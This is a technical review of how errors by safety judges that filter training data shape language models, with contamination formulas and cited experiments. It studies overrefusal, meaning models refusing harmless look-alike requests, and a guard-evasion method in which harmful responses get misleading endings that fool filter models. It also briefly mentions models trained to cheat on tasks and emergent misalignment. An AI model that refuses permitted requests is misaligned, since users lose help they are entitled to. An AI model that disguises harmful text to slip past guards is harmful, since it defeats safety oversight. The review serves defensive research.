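In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) trained a language model to tag parts of speech in tweets, with errors in up to 20% of the labels. The model's accuracy against correct test labels stayed high when the errors were random, but when they came from human annotators, it fell steadily as the error rate rose. The human errors were correlated with the text, so the model could learn them as if they were rules. A safety judge's errors also depend on the text, so experiments with random errors probably understate the damage a judge's errors do.

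Zhu and colleagues assume a constant matrix, but they suggest grouping similar texts because the assumption is more plausible within each group. With this method they detected label errors in about 2% to 15% of the items in 11 safety datasets, although people did not verify all of these errors. A developer who knows a judge's error rates for each group can likewise calculate c for each group from that group's base rate.

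### Why filtering is more than label noise

Much of noisy-label theory concerns classifiers, which train on every text together with a label that may be wrong. A filter uses the judge's label to decide whether a text enters the training set, and then discards the label. If p(x) is the share of text x before filtering and a(x) is the probability that the judge passes it, the share afterwards is

p′(x) = p(x) × a(x) / (average of a over the collection).

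A false alarm therefore removes a safe text from the data, and a miss leaves in an unsafe text for the model to imitate. Correct labels on similar texts cannot offset either error, because neither puts a wrong label in the data.

That kind of voting makes classifiers very tolerant of errors. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear classifier trained on model-written labels after an imperfect filter has removed some of the wrong ones. With random filter errors and unlimited data, the classifier reaches 100% accuracy if correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering, and 0% otherwise. With an α of 5% and a β of 20%, up to 83% of the labels could be wrong before filtering and the classifier would still reach 100%.

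This protection does not apply to a language model that samples its responses. If the model reproduces the mix in its training data, and 2.3% of that data is harmful, then 2.3% of its responses will be harmful, however much data it is trained on. Always taking the model's most likely response is closer to a majority vote, but this only helps for kinds of prompts where harmless responses outnumber harmful ones.

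The gaps can do surprisingly little harm. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own programs that had passed a set of tests. In one comparison, they kept the number of programs for each problem fixed and varied the errors (their "false positives" are misses here). Hiding three quarters of the correct programs, as a judge with an α of 75% would, changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.03 percentage points. Replacing a quarter of the training programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points.

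In a related experiment, the benefit of training fell almost in proportion to the share of incorrect programs in the training data. Accuracy improved by 7.39 points when all the programs were correct, by 5.37 when a quarter were wrong, and by 3.59 when half were.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to safety. First, Zhou and colleagues kept the full number of examples for every problem, so one correct program could stand in for another, but a safety judge that flags nearly everything on a topic leaves almost no substitutes. Second, a wrong program mostly wastes a training example, whereas a harmful response can teach the model something dangerous, so the damage from leaked harmful responses may not be proportional to c.

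### Filtering a model's output repeatedly

Some developers repeat the cycle. A model writes responses, the judge filters them, and the next version trains on what is left and writes the next batch. Assume that each version reproduces its training data exactly, including the harmful share, and trains on nothing else. Assume also that the judge's errors are random and its error rates stay fixed. The odds rule then applies once per round:

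odds of harm after n rounds = π / (1 − π) × (β / (1 − α))ⁿ.

In the main example, contamination falls from 10% to 2.3%, then 0.5%, then 0.1%. Contamination falls whenever β is smaller than 1 − α, that is, whenever J is positive. If errors are random, even a mediocre judge will eventually remove nearly all the harm.

The result is very different if the judge misses some kinds of harm more often than others. The 10% might consist of 9 points of obvious harm, such as crude threats, with a β of 0.1, and 1 point of disguised harm, such as dangerous instructions written like a safety notice, with a β of 0.9. The average miss rate is then 18%, slightly lower than before. In the first round, 0.9 points of each kind get through. In the second, 0.09 points of obvious harm and 0.81 points of disguised harm get through, so disguised harm is 90% of the remaining harm. False alarms do not affect this ratio,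 because they remove only harmless text.

| Round | Contamination if all harm had a β of 0.18 | Contamination with two kinds of harm | Disguised share of remaining harm | Judge's overall miss rate in that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% | |
| 1 | 2.06% | 2.06% | 50% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 1.10% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.95% | 99% | 82% |

With α at 5%, J falls from 0.77 in the first round to 0.13 in the third, even though the judge has not changed, because almost all the harm it was good at catching is gone. A developer who measured β only before the first round would expect contamination of 0.08% after the third, but the true figure is twelve times as high. Further rounds reduce the odds of harm by only about 5% each. If the judge passed all of the disguised harm, its share of the data would grow from 1% to about 1.8% after ten rounds, because false alarms would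 keep removing harmless text.

The makeup of the harmless text changes in the same way. The earlier judge flags 20% of the harmless text in one dialect and about 1% of the rest. One round of filtering reduces that dialect from 5% of the harmless text to 4.1%, which might go unnoticed, but five rounds reduce it to 1.8%.

These calculations assume that the model writes new text each round. Judging the same texts again is less useful because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out, repeated verdicts on one item are not independent: each item has its own probability of passing. Suppose the judge passes each obviously harmful text with probability 0.1 and each disguised one with probability 0.9. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowers the miss rate for obvious harm from 10% to 2.8%, but raises it for disguised harm from 90% to 97.2%.

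Removing duplicates can also raise the share of errors among newly added texts. *NOVA* (2026), which analyses AI systems that search for new knowledge, shows that errors can dominate a system's additions once valid new finds become scarce. With the judge from the main example, 2.3% of additions are harmful when a batch contains 900 new harmless texts and 100 new harmful ones. If a later batch contains only 100 of each, 17% of additions are harmful, even though α and β are the same.

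### How far real models depart from exact reproduction

A real model generalises from its training data, so it may change more slowly than the calculation implies, or improve on harm that the judge never catches. Change was slow, for example, when Zhou and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on computer games it had written, keeping only those that launched without errors. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would have written working games every time after one round. On types of game it had not trained on, the actual model's success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.6% after one round and 42.2% after three. However, writing a working game takes skill, and a tendency to give harmful answers might change faster.

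*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) examines errors the verifier cannot detect by dividing a model's mistakes into those the verifier rejects and those it accepts, much like the two kinds of harm above. In the paper's training loop, a stronger model corrects the rejected answers and the weaker model trains on the corrections, so the accepted mistakes are never directly corrected.

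The first experiment ran the loop on mathematics problems with real language models. The error rate measured by the verifier stayed near 3% for the delivered answers, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. But training made the weaker model worse, so this experiment could not show what happens to undetected errors when a model improves. In a simulation with a simple classifier, which did improve, undetected errors fell from 33% of answers to 25% and then levelled off. Some of what the classifier learned from detected errors carried over to undetected ones, which the exact-reproduction calculation rules out.

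The same researchers found another reason not to treat β as fixed. When one verifier checked models of different sizes on the same mathematics benchmark, its miss rate rose from 12% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 55% for a 14-billion-parameter one, because the stronger model's mistakes were more convincing. If the same holds for safety, β could rise from round to round simply because the model writes better.

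### Theory of repeated training on selected outputs

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published theory. In the paper's setup, a user picks one of K outputs, with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much users like output x. The next model trains on the picks. When K is large, each round multiplies the share of every output by e^r(x) and rescales the shares to sum to 1. Substituting the judge's pass probability a(x) for e^r(x) gives the selection formula above, so the odds rule is a special case.

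Ferbach and colleagues prove that this process converges to the highest-reward outputs among those the first model could produce. For a safety filter, the equivalent is the text the judge is most likely to pass, which may include some harmful text and exclude a lot of harmless text.

They also tested the process on images of ten kinds of object, using a classifier's confidence in its own answer as the reward. The reward was not designed to favour any kind of object, but their shares drifted apart over the rounds, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. Mixing real images into the training data each round kept the shares roughly equal.

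For a safety filter, mixing in original data can bring back harmful data that the filter removed. In the main example with random errors, where half of each round's training data is original data, contamination settles at about 5.6% if the original data is unfiltered and about 1.3% if the developer runs the judge over it first.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add malicious users who choose by a different reward. They prove that the true reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's current outputs, and that this is no longer guaranteed if the correlation is negative. The analogous condition for a pass-or-flag judge is that J is positive, because the covariance between being harmless and passing is π(1 − π)J. But a positive J does not guarantee a large improvement. In the example with disguised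 harm, J stays positive in every round, but contamination barely falls after the second round.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a verifier with a systematic bias. Their main model is a linear regression, and the verifier accepts data points that roughly fit its own estimate of the coefficients. At first, filtering removes noise and the regression gets more accurate. But over many rounds it converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong, and it converges faster when the verifier is stricter. When they repeated the process with a model that generates handwritten digits, strong verifiers produced large early gains that then levelled off, while with weaker ones the gains levelled off sooner or the images got worse.

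## False alarms: refused harmless requests and lost kinds of text

When a safety judge flags harmless items by mistake, deleting them leaves the trained model with fewer harmless examples of whatever the judge tends to flag. Replacing their responses with refusals also teaches the model to refuse harmless requests.

Suppose a fine-tuning set has answers to 10,000 harmless requests and correct refusals of 1,000 harmful ones. Among the harmless requests are 500 look-alikes, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which resemble harmful requests in wording or topic. The judge wrongly flags 60% of the answers to look-alikes and 2% of the other answers, so α among the answers is only 4.9%.

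| | Before filtering | After deletion | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes with an answer | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Look-alikes with a refusal | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Harmful requests with a refusal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Deleting the flagged examples leaves the model with fewer examples from which to learn the distinction, so it may learn a cruder rule, such as refusing anything that mentions killing. Replacing their responses with refusals gives the model evidence for that rule, because 60% of the look-alikes now have a refusal as their target.

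Few web pages contain refusals, so deleting pages from pretraining data is less likely to make the model refuse harmless requests than to make it worse at reading and writing the kinds of text the judge flags.

### Dialects and identities

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, and three more on filtered versions of C4. The filtering used Perspective API, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 left 85%, 57% or 22% of the collection. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, so over 99% of the documents removed by the strictest filter were ones Perspective had rated as probably not toxic.

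The researchers then compared the models' loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on documents scoring below 0.1 and by 34% on documents scoring 0.5 or higher, where an increase is desirable.

Filtering hurt the model's predictions of harmless text more for some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among sentences about four ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Filtering also hurt prediction of tweets in African American English more than tweets in White-aligned English. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the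 White-aligned tweets. These percentages include correctly flagged tweets, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from false alarms.

The model trained with the strictest filter still wrote some continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5, and 30.2% of these contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. One of the authors read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm share is 21% to 46% if none of the unclear cases are counted as false alarms. This small check covered text that models had written, so it is only indirect evidence about the deleted documents and can't be used to estimate what share of them were harmless.

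Welbl and colleagues also asked at least three people to rate the toxicity of each of several hundred continuations. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most continuations with very high Perspective scores to be non-toxic. Bayes' rule makes this expected, because when a model writes little toxic text, false alarms make up a larger share of the high scores.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary filtering. The thresholds were far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers consider advisable for content moderation. They also did not train a model on a random 22% of C4 for comparison. African American English appears in only 0.07% of C4 documents, so training on a smaller collection might disproportionately hurt a model's performance on it, whichever documents the filter removed.

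Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) had found a similar pattern a few months earlier in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium and tested the resulting models on tweets in African American English, equivalents in White-aligned English, and tweets with identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim", after using Perspective to exclude toxic tweets. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) increased disproportionately on the African American English tweets and the identity tweets.

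Only one of the four methods changes the training data, by training GPT-2 further on comments that people had rated nontoxic. The study's largest numbers come from methods that steer the model while it generates text, so they don't measure the effect of filtering training data. With one of these methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. With another, the model went from about three times worse on African American English to almost 400 times worse as the researchers increased the steering.

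Xu and colleagues trace the pattern to human labels. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Identity words also become associated with the toxic label because many toxic comments target minorities. A classifier trained on these labels can repeat the crowdworkers' false alarms on millions of documents.

The experiments by Welbl and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a larger model, using Wikipedia metadata instead of keywords to identify the topic. Both studies used classifiers built for online comments and models that are small by today's standards. They are good evidence that a filter's biases can carry over to a model, but they don't show how much harmless text a current guard model would remove.

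Loss can also fail to show that a kind of text has disappeared. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's outputs accepts every document with probability at least ε, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most

−ln(ε) / n.

Suppose a safety filter rejects 99.99% of 500-token documents about women. A model trained on the filtered data will almost never produce such a document, yet its loss on them rises by at most ln(10,000) / 500 = 0.018 nats per token, which is easy to overlook. A model that learned to reproduce the filtered outputs exactly would have the same problem. A developer should also count how often the model writes about a topic or in a dialect when it has the opportunity.

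### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but those requests also contain a lot of harmless wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether models learn to refuse that wording too. They used GPT-4o to remove only the harm from each harmful training request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. They call the harmless remainder a refusal trigger.

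They started with a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been largely undone. It refused 3.6% of the triggers. After they fine-tuned it only on refusals of the harmful originals, it refused every trigger. When harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in the training loss, it refused 71%. The refusal rate fell to 45% for loose rewrites that dropped several details of the trigger, so refusal spread most to requests that closely resembled the training data.

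Every refusal in this training data was correct. Replacing the response to a falsely flagged request with a refusal should make the model refuse similar harmless requests at least as much, because it directly trains the model to refuse a harmless request.

Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless examples for training alongside the refusals. One had about 22,000 samples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The other had 248 samples built from the triggers. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

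| Test | Before fine-tuning | With Alpaca | With 248 trigger samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general requests), refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| OR-Bench (hard look-alikes), refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests), not refused | 85% | 0% | 2% |

The 248 samples worked much better than Alpaca, with a small loss of safety, but they did not undo the damage. In the paper's results for this kind of fine-tuning, refusal rates never fall below those of the original model, although the paper says they do.

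The Alpaca result may also be unusually bad, since the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems even though its training data included 22,000 ordinary answers. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B refused 41% of OR-Bench prompts after fine-tuning on 20,000 Alpaca samples and 1,000 refusals.

In a further test that is more informative about deletion, Xue and colleagues replaced the trigger samples with looser rewrites. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% with moderately loose rewrites and to 60% with very loose ones, about as high as with Alpaca. The harmless examples closest to the harmful requests helped most, and a judge that reacts to topic or wording is especially likely to delete those.

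### The wording of the refusal

When a developer replaces flagged responses, the wording of the replacement matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. They split each safe response into a refusal statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained models on different combinations of the two and tested them on XSTest, a set of handwritten harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

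| Safe responses used to train Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement and rationale | 39% | 2% / 2% |
| Fixed "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 44% | 2% / 4% |
| 15 varied refusal statements and rationale | 55% | 2% / 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 2% / 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 4% / 5% |

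The friendly opening did almost as much damage as the refusal statement. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from repeating a fixed phrase, which the model can learn to produce whenever a request contains a risky word. Replacing every flagged response with a stock refusal would have the same weakness, and false alarms would pair harmless requests with that refusal too.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim used five keywords, "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", each of which appeared in about 51 of the 256 harmful requests. For each keyword, they made a version of the data in which responses to requests containing that word began with a refusal statement, while all other responses had only a rationale. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions per keyword.

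For every word, the model answered the fewest questions when the refusal statements were assigned to that word. Its compliance was 6 to 17 percentage points below the average for the other four versions. With 50 questions per word, the smallest differences are about three questions. Compliance on "money" questions also fell from 60% to 42% when the statements were assigned to any other word, so some of the effect was not specific to the keyword. Still, the experiment suggests how a judge that overreacts to one word could create a model that refuses harmless requests containing it.

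### Overrefusal without label errors

In the previous two experiments, training on correct refusals of harmful requests taught the models to refuse harmless ones too. A developer who finds overrefusal in a trained model therefore can't assume that the judge's errors caused it.

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, went further and removed refusals from the training data. They fine-tuned four base models on ordinary Alpaca examples and up to 1,000 harmful requests with harmful responses. For the harmful pairs, they reversed the usual aim and penalised the model for making the response likely. One of their two penalties was

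−log(1 − Q(y | p)),

where Q(y | p) is the probability that the model gives harmful response y to prompt p. The other also pushed the model away from words with similar meanings.

The models became safer, but they also began refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers plotted safety against overrefusal at different stages of training, and these models fell on the same curve as models trained on explicit refusals. They conclude that refusals in the training data are not the cause of overrefusal.

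The result supports the narrower claim that a model can develop overrefusal without seeing any refusals. The refusals a model does see clearly matter too. When Kim and Kim changed only the safe responses, the share of look-alikes answered rose from 39% to 71%, with little change in safety. The 2024 experiment also can't rule out label errors entirely, because the researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to choose the harmful responses and do not report having people check them.

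Lu, Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for how correct training can spill over. When a model takes a small training step on request x with response y, the change in its log-probabilities for another request x′ is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y).

Here η is the step size and G is the direction in which the training example pushes the model's output scores. K measures how strongly updating the weights on x changes the scores for x′, and A converts those scores into log-probabilities. The researchers apply the formula to the first token of the response, which often determines whether the model refuses.

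They estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. K between harmful requests and look-alikes was high and stayed high throughout safety training, so each correct refusal made the model more likely to refuse look-alikes. The formula does not depend on whether the label is right, so a mistaken refusal of a harmless request would spread to similar requests in the same way.

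To isolate the judge's share, a researcher could have people label a dataset, then train models that differ only in their treatment of harmless requests:

- A clean model trains on the correct answers.
- A judge-error model trains on refusals wherever the judge raised a false alarm.
- A random-error model trains on the same number of mistaken refusals, spread evenly over the harmless requests.
- A control model trains on the same number of additional refusals, all of them correct.

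If the clean model refuses 12% of new harmless requests and the judge-error model refuses 20%, the judge's errors add 8 percentage points. The random-error model shows how much of that increase depends on where the errors fall, and the control shows how much comes from having more refusals of any kind. Repeating the experiment at several values of α would show whether the refusal rate rises steadily or jumps once refusals outnumber answers on a topic. To study deletion, the researcher would remove the same items instead and compare the result with a model trained without an equal number of randomly chosen items.

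None of the studies discussed here planted false alarms at a known rate and then measured refusals. Kim and Kim's keyword experiment comes closest, but only harmful requests received refusal statements. The existing evidence makes it plausible that false alarms cause overrefusal, but it doesn't show how much overrefusal a given α produces.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

Whatever the cause, an obvious remedy is to train on answers to requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a collection of 16,000 such requests. One language model wrote candidate requests and another criticised them. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model in a test group refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training responses explain how the request could be safe or unsafe, answer the safe version and give advice about the risks.

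They fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from this collection. On OR-Bench, which they did not use for training, adding the 1,300 examples raised the share of look-alikes that received a full or partial answer. It rose from 53% to 77% for Qwen-2.5 7B and from 45% to 65% for Llama-3 8B. Safety on four sets of harmful requests stayed the same or improved slightly. Both models scored about 99% on the collection's own test set, but OR-Bench is the better guide because the test set came from the same process as the training data.

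Adding look-alikes to the fine-tuning data doesn't always work as well as using them in an earlier training stage. Lu, Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches with 250 look-alikes from XSTest. In the earlier stage, which they call contrastive refinement, they trained the model to give look-alikes and harmful requests different internal representations at a middle layer. They then applied ordinary safety fine-tuning.

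| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: OR-Bench answered | Qwen2.5-7B: safe responses to harmful requests | Llama-3-8B: OR-Bench answered | Llama-3-8B: safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and refusals | 34% | 95% | 59% | 93% |
| Same, plus look-alikes | 53% | 95% | 59% | 91% |
| Contrastive refinement first | 71% | 94% | 85% | 91% |

Contrastive refinement worked much better, and it reduced the measured similarity K between harmful requests and look-alikes, as expected from the explanation above. But it also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of general knowledge, from 45% to 39%, and answers from the model without the extra stage scored slightly better in an automated comparison.

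The method relies on correct labels. If a safety judge sorted the requests into harmful and harmless groups, its false alarms would put harmless look-alikes in the harmful group, and training would push them away from the harmless group.

Look-alikes worked less well for Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, who added 3,335 of them to the training data for Llama 7B, with answers from a model without safety training. The resulting model was less safe than one trained without them. When the researchers strengthened the penalty on harmful responses to compensate, the model sometimes answered in languages other than English.

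The results may differ from FalseReject's because the FalseReject responses discuss when a request would be dangerous, whereas the 2024 answers were simply helpful. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives some support to this explanation, finding that models fine-tuned to reflect on safety before responding refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. But the FalseReject and 2024 experiments also used different models, training methods and numbers of look-alikes, so comparing them can't show whether the answers caused the difference.

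Filtering can remove the harmless requests that would most help a model learn not to over-refuse. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples four responses to each harmless request written like a jailbreak and drops the request if a guard model, WildGuard, classifies all four as refusals. With an 8-billion-parameter model that refused 17.5% of the time, the pipeline lost 9% of the requests. It would have lost only 0.1% (0.175⁴) if refusals had been spread evenly over the requests, so they were concentrated on certain requests.

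Those 9% account for about half of the refusals, so the pipeline discards many of the requests for which good examples would help the model most. A developer could have a different model or a person write the missing answers. If the new answers go through the safety judge, its α on look-alikes matters more than its overall α.

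## Missed harms: how they reach the trained model

The contamination formula gives c, the harmful share of the filtered data, but not how that share affects the model. A trained model can give harmful responses much less or much more often than c, the rate expected if it reproduced its training data exactly, so researchers train copies of a model on data with different harmful shares and compare the results.

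### How much a small harmful share teaches

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so these comparisons need a baseline that separates the effect of harmful data from the effect of fine-tuning itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that does this. Every copy of the model gets the same amount of training on 6,000 questions and answers, and only the share of harmful answers varies. Each copy is then compared with one trained only on correct answers, not with the original model. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a dramatic drop in GPT-4o's accuracy and safety when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect, but the drop is relative to the original GPT-4o, so some of it may come from fine-tuning itself.

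Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset with a harm label for each pair. A moderation model then judged the fine-tuned model's responses to test questions. For the 0% figure, they trained only on the harmless pairs from the 30% set.

| Harmful share of training data | Harmful responses |
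|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 35.2% |
| 15% | 37.3% |
| 20% | 39.4% |
| 25% | 39.9% |
| 30% | 40.9% |

Even 30% contamination added only 9 percentage points to the rate the model reached on harmless pairs. Its helpfulness score hardly changed (0.504, versus 0.511 without harmful pairs), so a developer testing only helpfulness would not have noticed the damage.

In a much larger experiment, *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same text-to-image model from scratch on about 8 million images, varying the share that the guard model LlavaGuard labeled unsafe. It tested each model on 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts designed to elicit unsafe images.

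| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

In the second row, 1.2% unsafe data led to 20.6% unsafe outputs. The model produced 16.6% without any of that data, so the unsafe images added about 4 percentage points, more than three times what exact reproduction would add. Friedrich and colleagues describe the row as a 17-fold amplification, but that figure includes the 16.6% baseline. The effect then levels off, and it appears only on adversarial prompts.

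The same experiment tested whether the share or the number of unsafe images matters. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million instead of 8 million raised unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 26.2%. Keeping the share at 1.2% while shrinking the set to 1 million gave 21.5%, not significantly different from 20.6%. Unsafe images also come up more often during training when their share is higher, so the researchers doubled the training time of a model with a 0.6% share. Its unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. For large training sets, c seems to predict unsafe outputs better than the number of misses does.

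A test can miss the effect of harmful data if its prompts differ from those used in training. In one experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, varying the share that showed the model cheating on a task from 0% to 100%. The cheating examples came with a special system prompt. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, 3.2% to 5.9% of answers were misaligned, regardless of the share of cheating examples. The paper also reports that diluting poisoned data can strengthen its effect, so a developer should not assume that less contamination means less harm.

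The order of training matters too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on vulnerable code. Further training on a small number of correct examples suppressed the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different domain. The researchers therefore advise developers to prioritize checking data used near the end of training, though they expect such an easy repair only for this type of misalignment.

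### What gets through a good guard

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* considers a company that fine-tunes its model on data uploaded by customers. In the worst case, the customer uploads PureBad, a dataset of only harmful examples. The company runs a guard model over the data, deletes the examples the guard flags, and trains Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the rest. GPT-4o then judges the fine-tuned model's responses to two sets of harmful requests.

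| Training data | Guard's miss rate | Safe responses, AdvBench | Safe responses, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 90.2% | 75.5% |
| PureBad, unfiltered | | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| PureBad, filtered by Granite Guardian | 3% | 79.2% | 56.4% |
| PureBad, filtered by Llama Guard | 18% | 56.4% | 40.6% |
| PureBad with misleading endings, filtered by Granite Guardian | 34% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
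| PureBad with misleading endings, filtered by Llama Guard | 22% | 26.9% | 19.1% |

The better guard restored most of the lost safety on AdvBench, but its 3% miss rate still left the model 11 points below the original. Because the whole dataset was harmful, the harmful share of the data that passed, c, was 100% after every filter. A lower miss rate only reduced the number of harmful examples and the amount of training on them.

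In the last two rows, the researchers added a sentence to the end of every harmful response to make it seem harmless, using a different sentence for each family of guards. Llama Guard's miss rate rose only from 18% to 22%, yet safety on AdvBench fell from 56% to 27%. Four extra misses per hundred examples seem unlikely to explain a drop that large, so the examples that got through may also have taught the model more harmful behaviour than the earlier ones.

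The researchers also simulated a customer whose data included harmful examples by mistake, replacing 5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems with examples from PureBad. Without filtering, only 4.2% of the model's responses on AdvBench were safe, almost as few as after training on PureBad alone. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, a 10% share of harmful data did far less damage, so the kind of harmful data and the training settings can matter more than the share.

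After training on the mixed data filtered by Granite Guardian, the model gave safe responses 55.2% of the time. If Granite Guardian's miss rate was again 3% and it raised few false alarms, c was only about 0.16%. The comparison has no model trained on GSM8K alone, so it does not establish whether this share caused the remaining 35-point loss.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, give a reason to suspect the mathematics training itself. They fine-tuned four models on harmless datasets, including GSM8K, and Llama-3.2-1B was the only one whose rate of harmful responses rose on average.

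### Weighting a response piece by piece

A filter that keeps or deletes whole responses cannot separate the harmful and useful passages of a mixed one. *Shape it Up!* proposes to score the response as it unfolds and train differently on each piece:

1. Divide the response into short pieces, each five tokens long in the main experiments.
2. After each piece, give the guard the prompt and everything written so far, and record its probability that the text is safe, V.
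3. Train on each token in that piece with the loss V × CE + (1 − V) × λ × KL.

CE is the ordinary training loss, which pushes the model to reproduce the token. KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original, safe model. The constant λ, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the KL term.

In response B from the cleaning-products example, harmful instructions follow a proper warning. If V is 0.95 during the warning, CE gets a weight of 0.95 and KL a weight of 0.025, so the model learns to write the warning. If V falls to 0.05 in the harmful part, the weights become 0.05 and 0.475, so the model learns little of the harmful text and stays close to its original behaviour.

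With this method, safety on AdvBench after training on PureBad was 89.4%, close to the original model's 90.2%. With misleading endings, safety was 84.6%, compared with 14.8% for whole-response filtering. On the mixed GSM8K data, safety was 95.0% and mathematics accuracy was slightly higher than with filtering. With Llama Guard, the method reached 90.2% safety despite the guard's 18% miss rate. A yes-or-no filter gives full training weight to a response that narrowly passes, whereas this method keeps some of the pull towards the original model when V is 0.6.

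Some of this gain probably comes from the KL term rather than the smaller pieces. Filtering discards flagged text, but this method uses it to keep the model close to its original behaviour on harmful requests. In a separate test with misleading endings, increasing the piece length from 1 token to 15 lowered safety only from 86.9% to 81.5%. Applying the same loss to whole responses would show more clearly how much the small pieces contribute.

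The piecewise method's advantage over whole-response filtering also shrinks when the developer adds trusted safe examples to the training data. With those examples alongside PureBad, whole-response filtering reached 99.2% and the piecewise method 99.6%. Scoring the pieces took 0.43 minutes per 100 PureBad examples on eight GPUs. At that rate, a million similar examples would take about three days.

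The paper also proves an upper bound on the trained model's rate of harmful responses:

harm after training ≤ harm before training + √(2ε) + δ,

where ε is the average KL divergence between the new and original models' responses, and δ is the guard's worst miss rate on a piece. The bound is weak evidence for the method. It already holds without δ, because two models with similar response probabilities must have similar rates of harm. And once ε reaches 0.5, the right-hand side is at least 1, which any rate satisfies.

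### A weak filter that beat the labels

Choi and colleagues built their own filter from the internal activations of the model they were about to train. They represented each training example as a vector, subtracted the average vector, and found the direction v in which the examples varied most. They gave each example z the score (z · v)² and removed those with high scores, assuming that harmful examples lie further out along v. They set the threshold using 100 labeled examples.

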